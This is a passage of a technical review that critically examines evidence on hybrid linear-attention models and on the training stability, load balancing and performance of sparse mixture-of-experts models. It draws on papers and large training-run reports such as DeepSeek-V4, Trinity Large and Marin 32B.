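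The recommendation is reasonable, but the numbers behind it are noisy. DeltaNet's recall fell from 0.417 to 0.352 when the share of full attention doubled, then rose again. If single runs can vary that much, the table isn't enough to distinguish a ratio of three linear layers per full-attention layer from a ratio of six. Wang and colleagues also write that recall nearly doubles between ratios of 24 and three, but the averages in their results rise from 0.338 to 0.397, or 17 per cent. There is stronger evidence that a linear layer's performance alone is a poor guide to its performance in a hybrid. Without full attention, HGRN-2 had much worse recall than Gated DeltaNet, but at a ratio of six its recall was slightly better.

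Wang and colleagues left RetNet out of the recall table because they considered its scores insignificant. They report near-zero recall for it even in hybrids and attribute this to its fixed decay, which they say fails to protect information from far back. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because a full-attention layer has its own cache and does not need the retention layers to preserve a number. They did no ablation to test their account, and a problem with the training settings or the implementation could have produced the same scores.

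### Which layers do the remembering

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, reach a different conclusion about fixed decay. They alternated full-attention layers one for one with layers of lightning attention, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. Their version of lightning attention has the same fixed-decay update as retention. They trained models on sequences of 16,000 tokens, using 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and fitted curves to predict results at larger sizes.

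The ordinary loss was almost the same for every design. Long-text performance was measured with LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that focuses on tokens whose prediction needs distant context. The hybrids' LongPPL scores differed considerably after short training, but the differences shrank as training continued, and all the hybrids, including the one with fixed decay, approached the full-attention model's score.

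Two experiments by Qiao and colleagues suggest why. In the first, they limited either the full-attention layers or the other layers of trained hybrids to about 2,000 tokens of context. Limiting full attention made LongPPL much worse, while limiting the other layers barely changed it, even for Gated DeltaNet. In the second, they hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the model's internal vectors, one layer at a time. In the middle of the network, the classifier's accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers. The recurrent layers could in principle carry information over any distance, but after training these models relied on attention to do it.

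Even hybrids whose other layers saw only 128 tokens did well. At 0.66 billion parameters, one scored 46.1 on RULER, against 47.2 for full attention. If such a short window is enough, RetNet's soft window of up to about 2,000 tokens should not reduce recall to near zero, which makes the near-zero recall of RetNet hybrids more puzzling.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained their larger models on about 77 tokens per parameter, fewer than Qiao and colleagues' smallest budget, and the choice of layer matters most after short training. Wang and colleagues also used far fewer full-attention layers and trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. But Qiao and colleagues' evidence also has gaps. Their largest models have under a billion parameters, and at that size they trained only the full-attention model and the 128-token hybrid, so they predicted the convergence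 of the others from smaller models. They also did not run RULER on the hybrids with recurrent layers. They tested three efficient layers per full-attention layer only with the 128-token window. That mix had worse LongPPL than the one-to-one mix in small models, and the gap closed as the models grew.

The other layers still affect how quickly attention learns to retrieve. Attention heads that retrieve distant facts formed later with a window of 2,048 tokens than with a window of 128. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the large window already covers most of what next-token prediction needs, so full attention gains little from learning to use more distant tokens. In the recurrent hybrids, including the one with fixed decay, the retrieval heads formed faster than with the 2,048-token window, even though retention's slowest-decaying heads have a similar reach to that window.

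When Qiao and colleagues removed position encoding from the full-attention layers of the 128-token hybrid, its RULER score rose from 46.1 to 52.9, above the full-attention model's 47.2. Two hybrids with the same linear layer could therefore differ in recall because their attention layers encode position differently.

A larger model shows that a hybrid with fixed decay can still have good recall, assuming that its lightning attention uses the same update. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter hybrid in which three quarters of the layers use lightning attention and the rest use sparse attention, which keeps the whole cache but reads only selected parts of it. The hybrid scored 89.4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 71.7 for Qwen3-8B, a transformer of similar size. The comparison is far from matched, because the developers started from a transformer already trained on seven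 trillion tokens, converted most of its attention layers and then trained it on two trillion more, including texts of up to 520,000 tokens. They also used a selection algorithm to choose which attention layers to keep, and removed position encoding from those layers. The hybrid may have inherited much of its recall from the original transformer.

The three-to-one ratio in *MiniCPM-SALA* was based partly on small internal tests and two earlier models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, so its popularity does not independently confirm that it is best. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another three-to-one hybrid, whose efficient layers read summaries of distant text and have no recurrent state. Kimi Linear pairs full attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces both the fixed decay and the simple addition of retention, so any success it has is evidence for hybrids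 of that kind. A direct test of retention would compare recall over several runs between hybrids that have the same ratio, are trained on the same long texts, and differ only in the decay.

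## Controlled experiments on sparse mixture-of-experts

### How often sparse models diverge

The most direct way to measure stability is to train the same model several times from different random starting points and count the failures. Zoph and colleagues did this in 2022 with a sparse transformer that needed about as much arithmetic per token as T5-XL, a dense Google model. Every fourth feed-forward block was an MoE layer with 32 experts. They trained each version for 20,000 steps on text in many languages, because they had found that multilingual text makes instability more common. Two of the six unmodified runs diverged. They then tried six remedies, with three runs each:

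| Remedy | Stable runs | Perplexity compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | – |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | 1% lower |
| Random changes of up to 1% at the router | 3 of 3 | 2% higher |
| Dropout (zeroing random numbers in the network) | 3 of 3 | 7% higher |
| Plain feed-forward blocks instead of gated ones | 3 of 3 | 10% higher |
| No learned scale factors in the normalisation | 3 of 3 | 30% higher |
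| Tight limit on the size of each update | 3 of 3 | about 12 times as high |

Gated blocks and scale factors both multiply numbers that the model has computed or learned. Zoph and colleagues conclude that such multiplications improve predictions but make training less stable. A looser limit on updates would presumably have harmed quality less, but it did not reliably prevent divergence.

The experiment gives better evidence of how each remedy affects model quality than of how well it prevents instability. If a third of unmodified runs fail, three runs in a row would be stable by chance 30 per cent of the time, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies by stability. The evidence is stronger for the remedies taken together. Two of the 24 runs failed, both among the six without a remedy, which would happen about 5 per cent of the time if the remedies did nothing. The case for the z-loss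 is therefore mainly that it didn't reduce model quality. Its 1 per cent improvement in perplexity is smaller than the variation between runs. Zoph and colleagues also say that sparse models are less stable than dense ones, but all 24 runs were sparse, so this experiment doesn't measure the difference.

### Comparing balancing methods

Newer studies of balancing mostly compare loss, not the number of failed runs. Omi and colleagues replace the usual load-balancing loss with a penalty on the router's own parameters, which pushes the experts' vectors towards unit length and right angles to one another. The aim is to give similar tokens similar scores, so that they reach the same experts. The final perplexities were:

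| Active and total parameters of the MoE model | Training tokens | Dense | MoE, usual loss | MoE, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 million, 627 million | 19.9 billion | 19.47 | 14.09 | 13.69 |
| 761 million, 3.14 billion | 78.6 billion | 10.05 | 8.52 | 8.30 |

Omi and colleagues describe the gain as 36 per cent faster convergence, because the larger model needed about 50 billion tokens to approach the loss that the baseline reached after 78.6 billion. Measured by perplexity, the gain is 2.5 per cent. The figures differ so much because loss falls slowly late in training, when even a small improvement can take many tokens. The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage because its balancing loss had a weight of 0.01, whereas Wang, Gao and colleagues had found in their own models that 0.001 was a better compromise between balance and prediction.

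Chen and colleagues keep an auxiliary loss but replace the current batch's token counts with a running average of the router's probabilities over many batches. Their preferred version, φ-balancing with negative entropy, uses the logarithm of that average. The loss therefore distinguishes between experts with 1 and 2 per cent of the probability as strongly as between experts with 10 and 20 per cent, so it still responds to differences among rarely used experts. They compared φ-balancing with the usual loss by pretraining models with 111 million to 986 million active parameters. In a run of 10,000 steps, φ-balancing kept the experts' loads clearly closer to equal, and its validation loss was comparable or better.

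Both gains may partly reflect how many tokens the baseline counted together. Counting over a single Thai article, for example, forces the router to spread Thai tokens over all the experts, while counting over texts in many languages does not. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MoE Routing Testbed* with 98 configurations of a one-layer model with 50 million active and 270 million total parameters, trained on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. With 32 experts and four used per token, each language could in principle have four experts to itself.

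Falke and colleagues measured specialisation by the share of an expert's tokens that came from its most common language, counting only tokens typical of one language. They compared the usual balancing loss, the bias method and two algorithms that assign tokens to experts directly, and balanced the load over 1 to 64 sequences. With one sequence, weakening the balancing loss increased specialisation but made the load less equal. With more sequences, a model could have both greater specialisation and a more equal load, and the model's loss was lower. When the count covered enough sequences, all four methods worked well and differed little.

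This weakens the claim that the bias method is inherently better than a balancing loss. Falke and colleagues point out that much training software calculates the loss separately on each device, often over a single sequence, whereas the bias method uses the whole batch. An earlier study they cite found that the two methods performed equally well once both counted the same tokens. Chen and colleagues' running average also covers many sequences, and Omi and colleagues' penalty doesn't count tokens at all. If the baselines in these two studies balanced over only a few sequences, counting tokens over more sequences might have achieved some of the same improvement.

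The effect of counting more sequences also appeared in a larger model, with 0.8 billion active and 9.6 billion total parameters, trained on two trillion tokens. Falke and colleagues used the usual loss throughout and counted over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. In every case only about 4 per cent of tokens would have had to move for perfect balance, but the loss was lower when they counted over more sequences, especially on scientific papers and mathematics. They did not repeat the comparison of the four methods at this size.

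They also found that a strict limit on each expert's capacity reverses the recommendation. Specialised experts receive uneven numbers of tokens on any one device, so many tokens exceed the limit and are dropped. Strong balancing over a single sequence then gave the best results, because the harm from dropping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialisation. Dropped tokens therefore seem to matter more in pretraining than in Zoph and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

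Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, modified the bias method and describe the changes as necessary for stable training:

- They scale each correction to the pattern of the imbalance and subtract the average bias after every step.
- They add random noise to draw up a shortlist of experts for each token, then choose from the shortlist without noise. Experts just below the cut-off get some practice, but noise alone rarely brings in an expert with a very low score.
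- They fix the length of each expert's router vector, so that its score can't rise just because the vector grows.

The recipe also keeps a weak balancing loss on each sequence. It remained stable in models with up to 79 billion total parameters. These runs support the recipe as a whole, but they don't show how much each change contributed or how often the original method fails.

### Sparse against dense at matched budgets

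Omi and colleagues compared dense and MoE models with equal active parameters, training tokens and estimated compute. With the usual balancing loss, the MoE models' perplexity was 28 per cent lower at the smaller size and 15 per cent lower at the larger. The MoE models had 2.7 and 4.1 times as many total parameters, respectively, so the comparison shows how much a model can gain from extra memory when compute stays the same.

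An MoE model can process tokens more slowly than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token. *OLMoE* compares a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with an MoE model that has 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. The MoE model needed about a third as many tokens to match the dense one. But it processed only 23,600 tokens a second on each GPU, against 37,500 for the dense model, so it took about half as long to train rather than a third as long.

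Du, Gunter and colleagues at Apple (2024) argue in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training* that comparisons at equal FLOPs favour MoE because they ignore the time processors spend exchanging tokens. They instead measured the time per training step and compared the designs at 6.4, 12.6 and 29.6 billion parameters. MoE was still more accurate at the same speed at all three scales. This result depends partly on the software, because they chose a way of dividing the model among processors that kept the extra time per step small.

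The size of the advantage also depends on how sparse the model is. The *OLMoE* model used 19 per cent of its parameters for each token and saved about two thirds of the tokens. Tian and colleagues' model used 5 per cent and saved more than six sevenths of the compute. These are different experiments, but Sarkar and colleagues find the same trend within one set of runs. They trained models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the loss:

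L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the share of parameters that a token doesn't use. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. For a model with four billion total parameters and G = 4, the published constants give:

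| Active share of parameters | Training tokens | Relative compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 billion | 1 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 20 billion | 0.1 | 2.09 |
| 5% | 200 billion | 1 | 1.84 |

At equal total parameters, the sparser model performs worse when both are trained on the same text, but better when both are trained with the same compute. Li and colleagues found the same reversal between their dense and MoE models of about 6.5 billion parameters. This agreement is encouraging but indirect, because Sarkar and colleagues report the trend only from 50 per cent sparsity upward, which excludes dense models.

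For a fixed number of FLOPs, Sarkar and colleagues' formula always gives the sparsest model in the range as the best choice, with about 98 per cent of its parameters inactive. Hardware limits this, because models more than 96 per cent sparse use the GPUs less efficiently, and four servers with Nvidia B200 GPUs could not complete the planned computation for them in five days. When the researchers chose the sparsity to suit the cluster, the predicted loss was 0.031 lower than for the sparsest model. They checked their ranking of designs by training models with up to 250 billion total parameters, and the order did change when they counted the hardware's capacity instead of the model's FLOPs.

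*Slicing and Dicing* (2026), which covers models with up to 300 million active and 6.6 billion total parameters, also finds that more inactive parameters help, whether they come from larger experts or from more of them. The best expert size hardly changes as models become sparser, so it recommends adding experts instead of cutting the existing ones ever more finely. Sarkar and colleagues' runs also show a limit to small experts. Loss fell as experts shrank to a quarter of the width of an ordinary block and then levelled off, although the fitted formula predicts further gains.

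### Facts and reasoning

A lower average loss can hide differences between tasks. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argues that extra experts improve a model's memorisation more than its reasoning. In its theoretical analysis of memorisation, a router can divide the examples among the experts, so each stores only its share. Suppose a model must learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a million random sequences of 100-dimensional vectors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a dense model needs about a million parameters, all of them active. A one-layer MoE model with 100 experts needs a similar total, but only about 10,000 are active.

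To study reasoning, Jelassi and colleagues use a graph problem in which the model has to decide whether some node connects to both the first node and the last. In a one-layer model, attention gathers the information about the graph into one vector, which then goes to an expert. If the vector is too narrow to hold the information needed, adding experts doesn't help. At equal total parameters, an MoE model with 64 experts has vectors only an eighth as wide as the dense model's. They prove that with enough experts the MoE model becomes too narrow to solve the problem, while the dense model can still solve it.

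Small trained models behaved as the theory suggests. Adding experts did not improve accuracy at finding the shortest path through a graph, whereas widening a dense model did. MoE models memorised a phone book as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, while using much less computation.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained dense and MoE language models on 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. At equal total parameters, MoE models roughly matched dense ones on factual questions but did worse on common sense and mathematics. This comparison gives the dense models more compute, so the results with active parameters held fixed are more informative. There, adding experts continued to improve factual recall, while the gains in reasoning levelled off. Extra experts add little computation, so the practical question is how much reasoning improves for a given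 amount of memory.

Other results neither confirm nor overturn this. Du and colleagues had earlier found that MoE models did better overall for a given speed on a set of tests that included GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but they drew that conclusion from all the tests together. Falke and colleagues more recently improved one MoE model's predictions of mathematical text by changing its balancing. That gain isn't measured against a dense model, and predicting mathematical text isn't the same as solving problems. The theorem also covers only one pass through one layer, whereas a model that writes out its steps makes a new pass for every token. The 65-billion-token experiments don't test whether training in such reasoning would close the gap.

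### Calibration and perturbed inputs

When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80 per cent, it is right 80 per cent of the time. In the thesis on Bayesian routing, Li suggests that the abrupt choice of experts makes MoE models overconfident. For the experiments, Li used multiple-choice questions to fine-tune Granite 3.1, an IBM model with three billion parameters, of which about 800 million are active.

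The best of six new routers treats the scores as uncertain. A small extra network predicts how much the scores could vary and which tend to vary together, and the router averages its probabilities over many random draws before choosing the experts. On one set of science questions, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more than 94 per cent, with accuracy about the same. Across the test sets, the remaining gap averaged 1.5 percentage points. Given one medical question and one question from the school-level science it had been fine-tuned on, the model was more uncertain about the medical one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent with the ordinary router. The new router required about 1 per cent more computation.

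The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that routing caused the overconfidence. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make any model overconfident, and Li didn't test a dense model. The two baselines were the ordinary router and one that samples experts according to their scores. Neither baseline adjusts the model's final probabilities, a simpler correction for overconfidence that would also work on a dense model.

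Li also added random noise to the routers' inputs and compared the experts chosen before and after. In the layers most sensitive to noise, the ordinary router replaced roughly a fifth of its chosen experts, and the best new router about a twentieth. At the 1 per cent setting, the formula in the thesis adds noise to each of the vector's 1,536 numbers with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the whole vector's length. The combined noise is then about 39 per cent as long as the vector. That seems too large to call minimal, as Li does, and it makes some switching unsurprising. The count of replaced experts also doesn't show how much the model's answers changed.

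*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added MoE layers to ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and compared them with dense ResNets on images whose pixels had been slightly changed to cause errors. The MoE versions resisted these attacks only slightly better than the dense networks after normal training, but clearly better after training on attacked images. Resistance improved up to about eight experts and then declined, perhaps because each expert saw too few images. With one balancing loss, training on attacked images made the router collapse onto a few experts, some of which resisted attacks better on their own than the whole model did.

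Little of this transfers to language models. The router in these networks chooses experts for a whole image, not for each token. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word or character, and developers don't normally train language models on attacks of this kind. Pavlitska and colleagues cite one study of language models which concluded that MoE can be more robust than dense designs, but this depends heavily on how developers train and run the model.

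### Fine-tuning and low-precision weights

Early sparse models lost some of their advantage in fine-tuning. Zoph and colleagues note that Fedus and colleagues' largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, pretrained four times as fast as the previous best model but did worse than smaller models after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Zoph and colleagues compared sparse and dense models and found that they respond differently to batch size and learning rate. With badly chosen settings, the sparse model had almost no advantage over the dense one, despite its much faster pretraining. They suspected that sparse models were overfitting the fine-tuning data. Their own sparse model of 269 billion parameters, fine-tuned with settings chosen for it, set new records in 2022 on tests that included SuperGLUE. A developer who fine-tunes an MoE model with settings chosen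 for a dense one may therefore underestimate the MoE model.

Instability was less of a problem in fine-tuning, which Zoph and colleagues rarely saw diverge. Because fine-tuning normally includes dropout, they tested noise as a remedy in pretraining. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned existing MoE models, including one with 16 billion total and three billion active parameters. They report better results on mathematics, code and logic with φ-balancing than with the usual loss, but they compared only balancing methods and had no dense baseline.

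There is less evidence on low-precision weights. Omi et al. and Sarkar et al. trained in a 16-bit format, so their results don't show what happens when developers compress a finished model to eight or four bits per weight. MoE models have more to gain from compression because their inactive experts also take up memory. In the *OLMoE* comparison, the MoE model's 6.9 billion parameters take up 13.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while the dense model takes up 2.6. Four-bit weights would reduce the MoE model to about 3.5 gigabytes.

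Compressing an MoE model by rounding its weights carries two risks specific to experts. Rounding changes the vectors that reach later routers, so it can change which expert is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, even if the routers keep full precision. Compression methods that use sample text to adjust the rounding also have fewer tokens for each expert. With 128 experts and eight active per token, a sample of 100,000 tokens gives each expert about 6,250 on average, and a rarely used expert gets far fewer. A fair test would compress a dense model and an MoE model of equal quality by the same method and compare how much quality each loses.

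### From small models to large ones

Researchers study small models because they can afford to repeat the runs, but small models are also the least likely to become unstable. Zoph and colleagues chose the size of their test model because smaller models were rarely unstable and larger ones were too expensive to train repeatedly. They also recall that instability hampered the pretraining of an earlier sparse model, Switch-XXL, although nothing in smaller studies had suggested it would. Remedies can also fail to carry over to larger models. Fedus and colleagues had introduced the random changes at the router, but Zoph and colleagues found that these made predictions worse at the size of T5-XL.

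Measurements of quality have a similar problem. Falke and colleagues retrained their 98 small configurations on an ordinary mixture of training text and found that the loss no longer reflected how well each configuration combined balance with specialisation. A developer who chose a balancing method by a small model's loss on ordinary text could easily have missed the effect that appeared at 9.6 billion parameters. Their multilingual test shows the effect at small scale, but only because its eight languages are much easier to separate than the topics in a normal training set.

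The gap in size is still wide. Sarkar and colleagues' fitted runs go up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Among the models in Raschka's gallery whose names give an active parameter count, the largest has 49 billion, about 18 times as many. Large models also train for longer, which gives rare failures more chances to occur. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of diverging in any 20,000 steps, three test runs of that length would all succeed 97 per cent of the time, but a run 50 times as long would have about a 40 per cent chance of diverging.

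## What developers report from large training runs

For each full-scale run below, the developers describe what went wrong, what they believed caused it and what they changed. None of the runs has a matching dense model trained on the same text with the same settings, so they can't show whether experts or linear attention made training more or less stable.

### Loss spikes in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro (1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active) on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges". The loss spiked, and restoring an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily.

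The engineers found that spikes consistently occurred alongside outliers (abnormally large numbers) in the MoE layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. They call this a vicious cycle but don't describe its steps. One plausible version is that an update makes an expert's outputs very large, which changes the vectors that later routers receive. Tokens then move to experts that have not learned to handle them, and the next update disturbs the model further.

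DeepSeek's first remedy, anticipatory routing, delays the effect of parameter updates on routing. Normally the same parameters compute a token's vectors and pick its experts, so each update changes both at once. With anticipatory routing, the model at step t computes the vectors with its current parameters, θₜ, but uses experts picked with older parameters, θₜ₋Δₜ. With a delay of five steps, the tokens of step 100 would go to the experts that the model picked for them at step 95. At step 95, the software would load the data for step 100, run the model forward once to find the experts, and store their indices until step 100, so it wouldn't have to keep two copies of the model.

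This extra pass makes training about 20 per cent slower, so DeepSeek uses it only after a loss spike. When the software detects a spike, it goes back a short way, switches on anticipatory routing for a period and then returns to normal training. If the method were on for 5 per cent of the steps, it would add about 1 per cent to the training time.

The second remedy limits the size of the numbers inside the feed-forward blocks. V4's blocks use SwiGLU, which computes two vectors from the token's vector, applies swish to one (the gate) and multiplies it entry by entry with the other (the linear part). The products can be very large. For example, a gate value of 50 and a linear value of 60 give 3,000. DeepSeek clamps the linear part to between −10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10, so the product can't exceed 100 in size. There is no lower limit on the gate because swish never falls below about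 −0.28. Zoph and colleagues had found in smaller models that such multiplications improve predictions but make training less stable.

DeepSeek applied the clamp throughout both runs and reports that neither remedy made the models worse. It doesn't report how many spikes occurred with and without the remedies, and it says why they work is still an open question. The link between spikes and outliers is only a correlation. The success of anticipatory routing is some evidence that routing contributes to the spikes, because the method changes little else. However, each use also includes a rollback, which helped temporarily on its own.

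V4 also needed a safeguard unrelated to its experts. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to a single vector per token. V4 keeps four such vectors and mixes them at every layer with a 4 × 4 matrix, a design called hyper-connections. DeepSeek found that the basic version often became numerically unstable when it stacked many layers. If each mixing step enlarged the vectors by 10 per cent, 61 steps would enlarge them more than 300-fold. V4 therefore forces the matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1, so that mixing can't enlarge the vectors as a whole. The software does this by normalising the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. This repeated normalisation of 16 numbers gave V4-Pro such a high serial depth in Sheffield and colleagues' count.

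DeepSeek's account of its previous generation is very different. Its report on V3 (2024), a model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, describes a run of 14.8 trillion tokens with no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks. "Irrecoverable" leaves room for spikes that went away without help, but this was clearly an easier run. The balancing method can't explain the difference, because both generations combine bias updates with a weak loss on each sequence, as Li's survey points out for V3. Almost everything else changed:

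- V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3, and its training text is more than twice as long.
- V4 adds hyper-connections, compressed attention and Muon, a newer optimiser.
- Its router uses a different scoring function, and its first few layers contain experts instead of ordinary feed-forward blocks.

Any of these could have made training harder. DeepSeek also doesn't say how much of the trouble occurred in Pro and how much in Flash. If Flash was affected too, total size can't be the main cause, because Flash is less than half the size of V3.

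### Collapsing experts in Trinity Large

The first attempts to train Trinity Large failed more gradually. This open-weight model from Arcee AI and its partners has 400 billion total parameters, of which 13 billion are active. In each MoE layer, a token uses four of the 256 routed experts and one shared expert. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says that at first the loss fell and the experts were used roughly equally. Then the loads became uneven, some experts collapsed, and the loss stopped improving.

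They tracked the imbalance with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − average load) / average load

MaxVio is 0 when all experts are equally busy. In Trinity Large it would reach 63 if one expert were among the four chosen for every token. MaxVio stayed level for some time and then climbed suddenly as the experts collapsed, while the loss flattened without spiking. A developer who watched only for loss spikes might have mistaken this for ordinary slow progress.

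The team tried a lower learning rate and two changes to the normalisation layers. Each helped for a while before the experts collapsed again. Short of time, the team then made six changes at once:

- a new balancing method, called SMEBU;
- 16-bit arithmetic in place of an 8-bit format in the linear layers and experts;
- a z-loss, which keeps the model's output scores small;
- a weak balancing loss on each sequence;
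- ordinary feed-forward blocks in the first six layers instead of the first three;
- a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same training sequence.

After that the experts stayed balanced, and Trinity Large completed 17 trillion tokens.

SMEBU (soft-clamped momentum expert bias updates) replaces the standard bias rule, whose fixed step Sirovatka and colleagues suspect of causing the trouble. If the best value for a bias is 0.0104 and the step is 0.001, the bias can only jump back and forth between 0.010 and 0.011. With more experts, more biases jump at once, so the combined change is larger. Its length is 16 steps with 256 experts (the square root of 256) and about 11 with 128.

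The new rule makes the step shrink as the load approaches the average. For an expert with nᵢ tokens, where n̄ is the average:

vᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄

Δᵢ = λ tanh(κvᵢ)

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)Δᵢ

bᵢ ← bᵢ + mᵢ

The software also subtracts the average of all the Δᵢ before the third line. The team used λ = 0.0005, κ = 2 and β = 0.5. Leaving out that subtraction and the momentum in the third line, the two rules compare as follows at the same maximum step:

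| Expert's load | Fixed step | SMEBU step |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0005 | +0.00048 |
| 1% below average | +0.0005 | +0.00001 |
| 1% above average | −0.0005 | −0.00001 |
| Twice the average | −0.0005 | −0.00048 |
| Ten times the average | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

Because tanh levels off at 1, an extreme imbalance can't cause an extreme correction. In preliminary tests, a version without this limit evened out the loads quickly at first but led to instability later. The momentum term averages each correction with earlier ones, so random ups and downs in an expert's load partly cancel out.

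Oscillation is a sensible explanation, but the team did not test it. Two other Trinity models fit it. They had 128 experts per layer, used the fixed step and trained on ten trillion tokens without a spike, although they were also far smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits it less well. It has 384 experts and a bias step of 0.001, twice SMEBU's maximum, and DeepSeek reports spikes but no collapse. Unlike Trinity's first attempts, V4 also had a weak balancing loss on each sequence, with a weight of 0.0001. The Trinity team added the same loss, at the same weight, along with SMEBU, so the loss may have mattered as much as SMEBU.

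The z-loss, one of the six changes, can't have cured the collapse, because a bug had initially set its weight to zero. Later in the run, the team noticed the output scores growing and introduced the z-loss at a hundredth of the planned weight, because larger values destabilised the model. The other five changes remain candidates, and Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time for the ablations that would separate their effects.

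They also suspected the order of the training data. Their software cut long documents into consecutive training sequences, so one long document could dominate part of a batch and pull the model towards its subject. In the last phase of training, they added a buffer that holds thousands of open documents and takes the next piece from a random one. In a small internal experiment, the buffer made the size of the gradients much steadier. The kurtosis of the gradient size, which is high when extreme values are common, fell from 187 to 14.6 (a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3). In the large run, step-to-step variation in loss fell by a factor of 2.4 after the change, though the mixture of training text changed at the same point. Data order can disturb a dense model in the same way, so irregularities in an MoE run don't always come from its experts.

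Sirovatka and colleagues state that all three Trinity models "completed training with zero loss spikes". The claim covers only the completed runs, not the abandoned attempts to train the largest model. Most readers learn only the headline claim, and a less open developer could have made it without mentioning the failed attempts.

An expert can receive its full share of tokens and still add almost nothing to the layer's output, so balanced loads don't prove that every expert is useful. To find out, a developer has to switch experts off and see whether the predictions get worse.

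### Spikes without experts

Dense models have loss spikes too. One example is a standard Llama-style transformer with 32 billion parameters, which the open-source project Marin trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens in 2025 and described in a detailed retrospective. Marin's earlier training run for an eight-billion-parameter model had been stable with nearly the same recipe.

The larger model's loss spiked repeatedly from early on but recovered each time, so the team let training continue. The spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients, so after 56,400 steps the team lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. Later they limited the size of each update and skipped updates that were far larger than the recent average. These measures made the spikes milder but didn't stop them, and by step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes had become unavoidable.

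From that point the team tried three ways of continuing from the same saved weights:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt the optimiser's stored statistics | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Replaced the AdamW optimiser with Muon | Spiked slightly later, then the loss kept rising |
| Added QK-Norm to attention | Loss recovered within about ten billion tokens, with no more spikes |

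QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the layer takes their dot product. In this model each query and key has 128 numbers, so its length after rescaling is √128, before any learned scale factor. The dot product is then at most 128, and after the usual division by √128 each score is at most about 11.3. Without QK-Norm, the scores can keep growing as the query and key matrices grow, until softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token.

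This is better evidence about a cause than anything in the DeepSeek or Trinity accounts, because the three continuations started from identical weights. The comparison is imperfect because the team had not tuned Muon for this model, and the successful continuation also restarted the learning rate from a low value. But the spikes did not return during the remaining 3.7 trillion tokens, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) also describes the run as stable after the switch. The retrospective also warns against concluding that large dense models always need QK-Norm. A trial run with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it, and the Llama 3 team appears to have trained much larger dense models without it.

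Attention scores can also grow too large in MoE models. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 384 experts per layer. Moonshot's 2025 report describes a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes. In an earlier, smaller trial, attention scores had risen above 1,000 under the Muon optimizer. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head after each update. If the score is above 100, QK-Clip scales down that head's query and key matrices to bring it back to 100. For a score of 400, it would halve both matrices, which divides their product by four.

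Trinity's developers chose QK-Norm for the same reason, citing earlier findings that attention scores grow more under Muon than under AdamW. DeepSeek credits Muon with making V4's training more stable. They could both be right if Muon stabilizes some parts of a model and destabilizes others, but none of these runs tested that. K2's training run does show that a model with 384 experts per layer can train without loss spikes. The problem its developers had to solve beforehand was in attention, which MoE models share with dense ones.

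### Large runs with linear attention

Nobody has published a training run of a pure retention network near this scale. The closest substitute is the 456-billion-parameter hybrid MoE model described in *MiniMax-01*, in which seven of every eight layers use lightning attention.

MiniMax trained the model on roughly 11 trillion tokens. Late in training, the engineers saw abnormal gradient sizes, which they attributed to too high a learning rate. After 7.2 trillion tokens they lowered the rate from 0.0002 to 0.00013. This was a mild problem with an ordinary remedy, which suggests that lightning attention doesn't prevent a model from training at this size. But it doesn't show whether the abnormal gradients came from lightning attention, the experts or the remaining full-attention layers.

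Retention and lightning attention should avoid the failure that QK-Norm prevents, because they have no softmax. A hybrid model still has this problem in its full-attention layers, but it has fewer of those layers.

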